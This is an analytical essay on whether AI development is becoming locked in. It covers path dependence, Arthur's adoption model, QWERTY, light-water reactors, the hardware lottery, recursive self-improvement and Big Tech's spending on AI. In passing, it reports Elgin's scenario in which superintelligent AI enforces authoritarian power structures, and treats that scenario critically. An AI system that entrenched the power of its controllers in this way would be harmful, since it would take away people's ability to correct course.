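# Lock-in of AI development: how profit, ego, war and uncritical faith in AI could make a technological path irreversible

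## What it means to say that AI development is being locked in

People who say AI development is being locked in claim that a few companies and governments, acting in haste and for narrow reasons, are committing the world to a course in artificial intelligence that nobody will be able to change later. Those reasons are profit, the ambition of a few leaders, military rivalry, and uncritical faith in AI. The idea of lock-in comes from economists and historians of technology, who have long studied how an early choice can outlast the circumstances that made it sensible.

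The internet shows how early choices can last. In the 1970s engineers developed TCP/IP, the rules by which computers cut data into packets and pass them along. In 1996 the US Congress enacted Section 230, which largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that both still shape the internet. They add that people have given very little thought to the equivalent rules for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as who is liable when an agent does harm or how to trace its actions to the person who sent it. Section 230 would be easier to undo than TCP/IP, because Congress could repeal it by ordinary legislation, whereas replacing TCP/IP would take the cooperation of nearly everyone who runs a connected machine.

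### Three versions of the claim

Proponents of the claim that AI development is being locked in disagree about what is being locked in. The starkest version is in Duane Elgin's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Wisdom* (2025), which calls the perspectives behind present AI "narrow, shallow, short". They are narrow because they serve investors' profits and military power, shallow because they ignore life's larger purpose, and short because they look three to five years ahead. Elgin puts over 95% of AI investment in this class but cites no source for the figure. He expects superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, within five to ten years. He argues that correction becomes nearly impossible once such systems begin to program themselves, and that by the 2040s the narrow path is "essentially irreversible" because superintelligent AI will enforce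 the power structures of the day.

Elgin's evidence for these outcomes comes from his work with two AI systems, ChatGPT and Claude, exploring what would follow over fifty years from the narrow perspective and from his own "wide, deep, long" alternative. Under the narrow perspective, the systems "self-report" ecological collapse, authoritarian rule with AI as the enforcer, and a humanity split between an enhanced elite and disposable masses. Under the wide one, they predict a healing Earth and a democratic renaissance.

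The chatbots' answers are very weak evidence about the future. A language model produces text that fits its prompt, and a prompt that describes one policy as narrow, shallow and short and the other as wide, deep and long already implies which is better. Elgin wrote both descriptions and the long-range scenario behind them. He doesn't publish his prompts, the transcripts, the model versions or any probabilities, so nobody can check whether the answers would change if the labels were neutral, or if someone who favours the first policy had described both. The two chatbots' answers also aren't independent, since both were probably trained on much of the same writing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to become trusted forecasters by building a track record on questions whose answers people can check, but no such record exists for fifty-year scenarios. Treating the chatbots' answers as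 findings about the world is, if anything, an example of the uncritical faith in AI that is said to contribute to lock-in.

Elgin may still be right, but his thesis needs other evidence. He also infers which values end up in AI from who pays for it, but funding alone does not determine those values, and no chatbot could fill that gap. A firm that cares only about profit may find that customers will pay for honesty. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users in a competitive market will prefer truthful and reliable models.

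Another version of lock-in requires only rivalry and a small number of people in charge, whatever their values. Each company or state might prefer that everyone went slowly, but each fears that its own restraint would hand the lead to a competitor, so all of them hurry. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma: each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would do better if all cooperated. The work goes on even if most people fear the technology. On this account, when superintelligence becomes feasible, the head of a technology company or a leading politician will decide for everyone whether to launch it. That person, a rather atypical human being in either case, will reason that a rival would otherwise get there first.

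This argument's claims about competition and character are in tension. If competition leaves the decision-maker no real choice, a humbler leader would do the same, so character hardly matters. If character does matter, leaders have some choice, and the outcome is less settled than the argument implies. Both claims could be partly true, but a defender has to say how much competition and character each contribute to the outcome.

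MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss rivalry and the concentration of power at length, but their warning about early choices depends only on speed. If AI can substitute for human researchers, they argue, a century of technological progress could arrive in less than a decade, while people still think and institutions still meet at the old pace. One of their examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. To illustrate the problem, they imagine history running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to choose his response. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced into twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks". Under such pressure, MacAskill and Moorhouse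 warn, "early choices might be unreflective but hard to reverse", and that could happen even if everyone meant well.

Their version is the most careful and the most conditional. It holds only if AI can replace researchers and human judgement fails to keep up. They accept that AI advisers might improve that judgement, and they do not predict disaster. Their version concerns choices that are mostly still to come, whereas Elgin is talking about training already under way.

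The remedy depends on what is being locked in. If it is a set of values inside AI systems, as Elgin believes, the answer is to train them differently, and he thinks about five years remain to do so. If it is a race, better training at one company changes little while the others keep racing, and only an agreement among rivals would help. If the danger is that laws, treaties and precedents will be made in a rush, it makes sense to prepare them in advance.

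### Path dependence, lock-in and irreversibility

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on present merits and preferences. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) quotes the standard economic statement of the idea, that a small or passing advantage for one product or standard can permanently affect what a market ends up using, even though everyone chooses freely and in their own interest. This can happen without malice or error. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists the usual causes, including the need to coordinate with others, sunk costs, organisational routines, governance arrangements and accident, which often matter more than technical superiority.

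Path dependence is a weaker claim than lock-in. Almost everything with a history is path dependent to some degree, and showing that AI would look different if past events had gone differently does not show that nobody can change it now.

Lock-in is the stronger idea, and writers use the word loosely. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, it means that a past choice has put the alternatives effectively out of reach. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a researcher who started a group on lock-in risk, applies the word to any feature of the world that becomes stable for centuries or longer, and its author concedes that this is "a bit vague". The most exact definition is that of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. An important feature of the long-term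 future becomes locked in at a particular time, on their definition, if two conditions hold:

- Before that time, it is notably uncertain what the feature will look like in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability.

Suppose that five arrangements for controlling advanced AI each have a 20% chance of prevailing in the long run. Then an event raises one arrangement's chance to 90%, and the other four share the remaining 10%. The event has locked in that arrangement, or very nearly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would give, someone who had watched millions of civilisations like this one but still treated things like the weather as random. So if people merely discover which outcome was coming all along, they become less uncertain,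 but nothing has been locked in.

The definition also allows for a future that keeps changing. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after superintelligence arrives. Either country's government might change greatly over the following centuries, but which country became dominant could still make a lasting difference.

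Lock-in can be defined by probabilities or by what people can or cannot do. Toby Ord took the second approach in *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in means that key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject this because it raises the question of who would be making the change, which is hard to answer if, say, somebody has designed the beings in power to dislike it. MacAskill has a simpler case in mind, in which rulers could alter their society whenever they liked but never do. Change is possible in such cases, but he regards them as central to what people mean by lock-in.

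This definition is imprecise, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a drop counts as significant. Forethought's essay also accepts that no clear boundary separates lock-in from other path dependence. Saying that AI development is being locked in is therefore a claim of degree, and anyone who makes it should give at least a rough estimate of the odds before and after.

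A step is irreversible if those able to undo it would not make the sacrifices needed to undo it in time. Reversibility therefore depends on who can act, what they would have to give up and how long it would take. By this definition, Section 230 is reversible if enough legislators want to repeal it. TCP/IP is probably irreversible, although replacing it is physically possible. A government might be able to close a data centre that its owner would never give up. A repair that takes ten years comes too late if the harm occurs in two. The definition also covers steps that rulers could undo but never will, since they would sacrifice nothing for a change they do not want.

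An action can be irreversible without causing lock-in. A company that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, yet the range of possible long-run outcomes may be as wide as before. The point of no return can also pass before anything looks permanent. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are secure for only ten years, but who use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. An observer in year five would see a fairly ordinary government with about five secure years left.

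### Bad, hard to leave, and badly motivated

People who say AI development is being locked in usually combine three claims: that the present path is bad, that it is hard to leave, and that profit, ego, war and blind faith in AI caused it. Any of these could be true without the others.

A path that is hard to leave may be a good one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that people might want to secure basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may even be necessary to keep bad values from taking hold permanently. They also admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and remains open to changing its mind. So evidence that AI development is hard to redirect is not evidence that it is heading somewhere bad. Harmful developments can also be easy to reverse,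 as when a company withdraws a harmful AI product a week after selling it.

The claim about motives is also separate, because the motives that started a development may have little to do with what keeps it going. TCP/IP persists because everyone uses it, whatever its designers had in mind, and better motives today would not displace it. The same motive can also work for or against lock-in. The hope of profit ties an established firm to its existing methods but gives a newcomer a reason to overturn them. The list of four also leaves out some causes. Haste is one, as MacAskill and Moorhouse make clear, and law is another, since regulation can shape how AI behaves. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests, in line with China's content rules.

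These three questions call for different evidence. Whether the path is bad depends on forecasts and values, whether it is hard to leave depends on costs and probabilities, and what caused it depends on who decided what and why. The three are easy to blur, as in Elgin's essay, which moves from the motives of investors and the military to a permanent dystopia with almost nothing in between about costs or about who could intervene.

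### What a judge of the claim must ask

Six questions follow from all this.

1. Which path? The word could refer to a technical approach, such as the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots. It could also refer to the few companies in the lead, to the race between states, or to the values inside the systems. *Expert Assessment* distinguishes lock-in of infrastructure, of ideas and institutions, and of governance. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others: engineers could abandon the transformer tomorrow and the race would continue.

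2. Instead of what? There has to be an alternative path, a course that was open and that people would have taken had an earlier decision gone the other way. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) examined alternative AI projects and found that they succeeded when they could align with a commercial opportunity. They failed, or larger players absorbed them, when others could copy what made them distinctive. The commercial success of the dominant laboratories does not show, on this analysis, that theirs is the only credible route. Then again, a credible route that nobody would have funded is not much of an alternative.

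3. What reinforces it? Something must make leaving harder as time goes on, or else the path is merely popular. In software development, according to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), AI models, tools, training data, benchmarks and engineers' skills now strengthen one another.

4. What drives it? A useful test for each of the four motives is to ask how much would change if it vanished and the other three stayed.

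5. What would reversal cost? The bill may come in money, in lost benefits or in military security. It matters whether the bill is growing, and how fast, because a cost that stays flat gives people time to wait and learn.

6. Who could pay? A cost that would ruin one company may be bearable for a government, and a step that one government dare not take alone may be possible for several together, if each can check that the others comply. The hardest case is the one in which the only party able to pay is also the party that gains most from the path as it stands.

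## Testing whether a path reinforces itself and what it shuts out

A technology has increasing returns when each adoption makes the next more attractive. The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) with an island where cars all arrive at about the same time and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. At first they drive on both. But if more of them start keeping to the left, keeping to the right becomes more dangerous, and before long everybody is on the left. Something as small as a dog running into the road on the first morning may have decided the side. Nobody could have predicted it from the drivers' preferences, and it need not be the better side. Small rewards for individual drivers who changed sides would probably achieve nothing.

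Arthur turned the example into a model simple enough to work through by hand, best known from his article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

### How a small lead becomes permanent

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace something obsolete. Adopters arrive one at a time, each when their old equipment wears out, so nobody can wait. Each picks whichever technology offers them more at that moment and keeps it for good. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price or promote it. Half the adopters prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. The random order represents what Arthur calls "historical small events", which are whatever an observer who knew all the costs and preferences would still not know.

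Now put in some numbers. Before anyone has adopted anything, an A-lover values A at 10 more than B, and a B-lover values B at 10 more than A. Each earlier adopter of a technology then adds 0.5 to its value for everyone who comes later. If n_A people have adopted A and n_B have adopted B, a B-lover gets 10 + 0.5n_B from choosing B and 0.5n_A from choosing A. So the B-lover goes over to A when

0.5 × (n_A − n_B) > 10, or n_A − n_B > 20.

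In the same way, A-lovers go over to B once B leads by more than 20.

Until one of these things happens, the lead is equally likely to rise by one, when an A-lover arrives, or fall by one, when a B-lover does. Once it reaches 21 in either direction, both kinds of adopter choose the leader, and every further choice lengthens the lead. Such a symmetric random walk takes 21² = 441 steps on average to get that far from its starting point. The standard deviation is about 360, so some markets would tip after a hundred adoptions and others only after a thousand.

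| A's lead | What a B-lover gains by choosing B over A | Chance that A takes the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 74% |
| 20 | 0 | 98% |
| 21 | −0.5 | 100% |
| 200 | −90 | 100% |

The right-hand column corresponds to lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, a sharp fall in uncertainty about the long run. A lead of 10 only makes A the favourite. The middle column shows how much one person must receive to choose B instead of A. When A leads by 200, a B-lover must receive more than 90 and an A-lover more than 110.

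Paying one adopter hardly helps, either, because it lowers the payment the next one needs by only 0.5. To bring A's lead down from 200 to 20, somebody would have to pay 180 adopters in a row, at a total cost of nearly 10,000, and A would still be the strong favourite. At the start, by contrast, paying every A-lover among the first 21 arrivals to take B would have cost about 50 and settled the contest in B's favour. If governments want to keep both technologies alive, Arthur warns, small subsidies won't revive the loser and large ones may drive out the winner.

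None of this happens under constant returns, where earlier adoptions don't make a technology more valuable to later adopters. A-lovers and B-lovers then always choose the technology they prefer. Chance still produces a gap between the number of A and B adoptions, but it grows much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 adoptions, the gap would typically be about 100, so A's share would be within roughly half a percentage point of 50%.

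Diminishing returns pull the shares together, as with hydroelectric power, where the first dams take the best sites. If each earlier adopter subtracts 0.5 instead, even A-lovers choose B once A leads by more than 20, so the lead shrinks again. In the long run, the order of arrival doesn't matter, and a modest tax or subsidy still changes how many people choose each technology.

Even increasing returns may not be enough to cause lock-in. If the benefit from earlier adopters stopped growing at 9, it could never outweigh a preference of 10, and both technologies would survive. Anyone who says that a path reinforces itself should therefore explain what each adoption adds to the next, and whether the benefit stops growing before it outweighs the preferences of people who want something else.

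### When the wrong technology wins

Neither technology in the example above is better overall, but Arthur's 1989 article also contains a case in which the worse one wins. At the start, each adopter would get a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B, but A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten adoptions and B's would rise by 3. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever adopts B. Yet after thirty adoptions, B's payoff would have equaled A's after the same number. If payoffs rise only after every tenth adoption, a hundred adopters would get a total of 1,450 from A and 1,750 from B.

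If such cases are common, Arthur reasons, history should contain abandoned technologies that were, or could have become, as good as the winners. He suggests the steam car as an example. Petrol cars gained their decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars. In 1970 a NASA study concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. A technology with seventy years of development will usually beat one that engineers dropped, regardless of which was more promising at first.

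Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this reasoning in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). What do the adopters know, they asked? If everyone knows the payoffs and benefits from later adoptions, everyone can see that B will be better and choose it. If nobody knows, it makes little sense to say that people chose wrongly. And if only a few people know, they can profit from it. Someone could buy the rights to B, sell it below cost until enough people use it, and recover the money later. For a bad technology to win avoidably, somebody must know better and fail to act on a profitable opportunity. Liebowitz and Margolis accordingly distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

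- **First-degree:** an early choice persists, but it does no harm.
- **Second-degree:** the outcome is worse than an alternative would have been, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- **Third-degree:** the outcome is worse, and a feasible way of recognising and reaching a better one exists or existed.

They accept that harmless persistence and unforeseeable mistakes are very common. They count only avoidable mistakes as market failures, and doubt that these occur often. They also include the cost of organising a change, so they don't consider a switch a missed opportunity if it would have cost more than it gained.

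The typewriter keyboard became the test case. Christopher Sholes devised the QWERTY layout in the 1870s to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY won largely because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. David also repeated the claim that a typist who retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout of the 1930s would recover the cost within ten days. If that were true, offices all over the world would be ignoring an investment that quickly pays for itself, which would be third-degree path dependence.

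The claim that the Dvorak keyboard is far better than QWERTY probably isn't true. Liebowitz and Margolis showed in 1990 that it came from dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that gave Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. In *Path Dependence*, Douglas Puffert reports an estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, but accepts that the cost of switching would exceed the benefit. But he also finds that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. They suggested that manufacturers could have taught typing on other layouts, but didn't show that any did so when it mattered.

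David later replied that third-degree path dependence was incoherent and that his critics had misunderstood the issue. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. According to Puffert, David and Arthur call an inefficient outcome locked in when people cannot profitably remedy it. Liebowitz and Margolis were looking for an inefficient outcome that people could remedy but had not.

For AI, a mistake may be bad enough even if nobody could have foreseen it. Someone who fears lock-in need only show that the path could turn out badly and that by then nobody would pay to leave it, not that investors are now passing up a better technology they could adopt cheaply. The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis still applies to anyone who also alleges folly or greed, because that person must say what better course was available and who could have known it was better.

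Puffert does offer one plausible example of an avoidable error, in which British railways kept using small coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimates that larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and brought society a return of about 24%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to compensate their owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The change came only after the state nationalised both the railways and the mines. Before then, the gains and the costs fell on different parties. Whether this error was third-degree depends on the cost of the institutional change, which Scott did not calculate.

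### How a submarine engine came to power cities

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI, since military need, a forceful personality and commercial contracts all influenced its development. Reactors differ in their coolant and in the material that slows the neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both purposes. Other designs use heavy water, or graphite with a gas as the coolant. In the early 1950s nobody knew which design would produce electricity most cheaply or safely.

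The US Navy had the narrower problem of fitting a reactor into a submarine. Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, backed pressurised light water, which allowed a compact design. He pushed the project through with little patience for anyone who obstructed him. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, was at sea by 1955. Rickover's organisation then directed the building of the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 with the same type of reactor.

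*Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), by the economist Robin Cowan, describes what followed. In Puffert's summary, the American government wanted to show quickly, during the Cold War, that nuclear technology had peaceful uses. It cared more about that than about finding the most efficient design, and the submarine reactor was already available.

Commercial contracts then spread the light-water reactor. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse, which both sold this design, offered electricity companies complete plants at a fixed price. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) credits these "turnkey" offers with reducing the buyers' uncertainty and securing both manufacturers their first full-scale commercial orders, while demand for electricity was growing fast. Both firms lost money on the early plants. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a technology to act this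 way, selling cheaply at first in the hope of profiting later. But here the low prices drew buyers to the design that two large firms happened to sell. An owner's subsidies can correct a market's bad choice only if the better technology has an owner with enough money to pay for them and the willingness to risk it.

After that, experience was enough to keep light water ahead. Engineers learned from each plant they built, which made light water the sensible choice for the next buyer too. Cowan attributes its dominance largely to this early adoption and heavy development, although he treats it as inferior to other designs. By the end of the 1960s France had decided to abandon its own gas-cooled reactors for light water. Canada kept to heavy water, so a country willing to support its own industry could stay out. The motives and personalities that first put light water ahead, including Rickover's,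 mattered little to an electricity company choosing a reactor in 1975.

*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post, confidently claims that light-water nuclear reactors blocked designs that were both safer and more economical. It uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "technological momentum" for the commercial, institutional and regulatory attachments that make a large technology so hard to replace. This momentum is easier to establish than the superiority of the blocked designs, because a path that shuts out its rivals also prevents people from gathering most of the evidence about how good they would have been. The argument that other reactors might have proved superior with equal development rests on physics and engineering, and no country gave them equal development. They may look attractive partly because so few exist that engineers have had little chance to discover their faults.

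The three degrees don't quite fit this case. No official in the 1950s knew that another reactor was better, so the choice looks like an unforeseeable mistake, if it was a mistake at all. But officials were aware of how little they knew, and they chose to move quickly rather than find out more. Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that the Cold War justified the hurry. They may be right, but the people who made that judgment were not the ones who would be buying reactors for the next half-century.

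### Where AI development reinforces itself

Whether AI development reinforces itself depends on which part is meant. The evidence is clearest on whether a firm's lead reinforces itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. If having the best model made it much easier to build the next one, a single firm should have pulled away in that time, but none did.

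This is evidence against lock-in to one firm so far, but it does not rule out lock-in later. In the worked example above, the lead changes hands ten times on average before one technology takes the whole market, so we should expect a run of changes in a market that will later tip as well as in one that never will. A lead in capability also does not measure how firmly customers are attached to a supplier. And counting changes of lead cannot show whether the market is open to new firms or closed to all but three or four rich ones that take turns leading.

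The technical approach is harder to dislodge. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker named one reason. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than other ideas. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had the method for training them by the late 1980s, but neural networks need enormous numbers of simple calculations done at once, and ordinary processors worked largely step by step. Graphics chips, developed to improve video games, could do this. In 2012 a team trained an image-recognition network on two such chips and beat the competition by a wide margin.

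Success then attracted software libraries, students and chips designed for neural networks, and spending on data centres now adds to the advantage. An idea that needs a different kind of computing faces the same obstacle neural networks once did. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was promoting in 2017. Some of its operations run badly on chips built to multiply large tables of numbers.

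*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) describes the same trap in the sciences generally. A doctoral student spends years mastering the existing methods and so has a strong reason to keep using them. Reviewers trained in those methods judge new proposals, and funding agencies want preliminary results, which are easiest to get with the methods everyone already has. Mabrok compares science to a walker who always heads downhill and ends up in the nearest valley, where no small step leads lower, though a deeper valley may lie beyond the ridge. He argues from case studies and doesn't measure how much better other approaches might be. He suspects, for instance, that physicists haven't solved turbulence partly because they describe fluids with the wrong mathematics, but the problem might simply be difficult.

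The history of neural networks is also evidence against permanent lock-in. They were at a disadvantage for about a quarter of a century, then prevailed because of a development in an unrelated industry. Neural networks have also changed a great deal while running on the same family of chips. After 2017, the transformer displaced earlier designs for handling language, partly because it made better use of graphics chips. AI developers therefore seem fairly committed to a style of computing, but much less committed to any one design that runs on it.

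Another alternative path would use narrow tools, each built for one job such as predicting the shapes of proteins, instead of general-purpose agents. Agents, however, seem to bring increasing returns. In software development, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* describes how AI agents can derive plans, code and tests from written specifications. Agents can now also draw on records that engineers used to keep for diagnosing faults when making later decisions. A company that arranges its specifications, tests and records this way makes the next agent more useful to it, whoever supplies that agent.

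Narrow tools may still survive. Arthur notes that two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s. The mule was less efficient but could handle a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different cottons. Specialised AI could survive for similar reasons in jobs where accuracy, low cost or easy checking matters. Narrow tools are more likely to lose investment than to disappear. If talented researchers and patient funders all move to general agents, narrow tools will fall behind in areas where they might have done well, and their poor performance will then seem to justify the neglect. Nobody has measured how far this has gone, so lock-in to general agents is a plausible guess for now.

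AI development could reinforce itself most strongly through the use of AI to speed up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) separates two things that people often conflate under the name "recursive self-improvement": feedback loops and self-sustaining acceleration. In a feedback loop, what a system produces today becomes an input to the system tomorrow. Most technologies have such loops, and AI has had them for a long time. Self-sustaining acceleration is much rarer. It requires AI to be enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training.

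As a simplified example, suppose that AI tools make research 10% more productive, and that the better models which result add another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. All the gains together come to about 20%, after which the loop adds almost nothing. If the successive gains were instead 10%, 12%, 14.4% and so on, progress would keep accelerating with the same people and the same machines. So AI could be doing much of the work in a laboratory without having set off a self-sustaining acceleration. Whether fully automating AI research would set one off also depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next, although some writers treat full automation as enough.

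Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration from elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to a change in another. If AI research met that condition, Arthur's model would understate the danger, because it gives each adoption a fixed effect, while here the effect would grow. A modest lead might then quickly become decisive, but only if the leader could keep rivals from sharing its gains.

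AI that speeds up research could also make a technical approach easier to leave. Much of the cost of abandoning one kind of chip comes from rewriting software, which AI systems do increasingly well. They could also test neglected ideas that no doctoral student would risk a career on. According to Mabrok, AI could explore neglected frameworks, but it could also amplify lock-in. Which happens depends largely on what laboratories use these systems for, and a firm under pressure to release its next model will mostly use them to improve the current approach.

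### Whether it would have happened anyway

Saying that a path has shut something out assumes that something else could have happened. Technological determinists doubt this. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes the strong form of their view, in which technology develops according to its own logic and dictates how society changes. In the weaker form, society pushes back, but technical momentum has more influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is more guarded than strong determinism. It holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

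Determinism conflicts with the claim that AI is being locked in, though people sometimes take it as support because both imply that the course is hard to change. Lock-in closes off paths that were once open. If advanced AI was always going to arrive in its present form, no other path was ever open, and the profit motive and the ambition of a few leaders decided only who would build it.

The history of invention offers some support for inevitability. It has many coincidences like that of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Friedrich Engels made a similar point about politics, saying that without Napoleon someone else would have filled his place. Arthur argues that this depends on the returns. Under constant or diminishing returns Engels is right, because accidents average out and the same result arrives by one route or another. Under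 increasing returns an accident can decide the outcome. Whether a technological path was inevitable is therefore partly a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one part of AI to another.

Scenarios of AI's future often include only one kind of feedback. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes two accounts in which people gradually lose power to AI for this reason. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse. They include no loop in which wider use provokes resistance that slows further use, similar to the diminishing returns in Arthur's model. Such resistance is common in the history of technology. The paper grants that determinism helps identify hard limits, such as those of physics and energy, that will constrain any future system.

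It also borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor of a new technology as a door that people must still decide to walk through. They choose once when they invent the technology and again when they adopt it. The metaphor suits a single decision-maker better than a large group. If twenty companies and governments each had a 10% chance of going through the door and decided independently, the chance that all of them would stay outside would be about 12%. Unless they decide together, it can be nearly inevitable that at least one goes through, even though each is free not to.

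Even if Bostrom's conjecture is true, it concerns only what people will eventually be able to do. It doesn't determine when they will be able to do it, who will get there first or which design they will use. It also doesn't determine the order in which capabilities arrive, so methods for checking what an AI system is doing might come before very powerful general agents or long after them. Similarly, some form of nuclear electricity was probably on its way once physicists had split the atom, but it did not have to come from a reactor design developed for submarines.

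## Judging how far profit holds the path in place

Of the four motives that people blame for locking in AI development, profit is the easiest to measure, because companies publish accounts. The profit motive can keep a company on its course because of money the company has already spent, payments it still owes and revenue it expects.

Suppose a firm has spent $10 billion on a data centre and owes another $3 billion under contracts it cannot cancel. Finishing would cost a further $2 billion and bring in $4 billion. The $10 billion is gone whatever happens, so a rational manager ignores it and finishes, because finishing gains $2 billion. The $3 billion is also owed either way, so it doesn't change that decision, but it may determine whether the firm survives. If the firm has $1 billion in the bank, it can pay its debts only by finishing, and will go bankrupt if it stops. If the expected revenue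 fell to $1 billion, finishing would only add to the loss.

### Money already spent

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, much of it on AI.

If the companies spend $725 billion on equipment that lasts five years, it loses $145 billion of its value each year. After electricity and staff, the equipment must earn at least that much annually to cover the depreciation, or about $182 billion if investors also want an 8% return. If the companies spent the same amount every year, their annual depreciation would reach $725 billion by the fifth year. The actual amounts are somewhat lower, because part of the money goes on buildings and power connections that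 last for decades.

Now suppose the equipment earns only $60 billion a year above its running costs. The owners will recover only $300 billion of their $725 billion, but they will keep the machines on, since switching them off would forfeit the $60 billion a year as well. When the machines wear out, the owners will not replace them. For a rational owner, then, past spending on AI equipment holds the path in place for about as long as the equipment lasts.

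People are not always so rational. For *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer gave randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price went to about 4.1 plays and those with a discount went to about 3.3. They all held the same tickets, and none could get the money back.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether technology companies make the same mistake. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion in 2026 even as growth in its search advertising slowed, and that its shares lost nearly $500 billion of their value in one day in late October. Alphabet could have been stubborn, but the revenue of Google's cloud division had also doubled in a year, which is a good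 reason to keep building.

### Payments still owed

The largest companies can no longer pay for all this from their earnings. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), Google, Meta and Amazon each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, while Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion by selling shares. Five technology companies also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

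These bonds give the companies little reason to keep building. According to the same article, seven large technology companies, including four of those borrowers, made a combined net profit of about $142 billion in the third quarter alone. Firms that profitable could stop building and still pay their bondholders. Their long leases on data centres are a heavier and less visible burden.

A laboratory with no older business to fall back on has less room to change course. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion. OpenAI, its main rival, has filed its papers confidentially, so outsiders know less about its finances.

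The commitments have grown even larger. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 10 November filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Roughly three-quarters of the $895 billion Anthropic has committed to spend on data centers is firm. The other $214 billion or so depends on conditions or on rights to terminate. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it doesn't use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), but it can leave a large contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from March.

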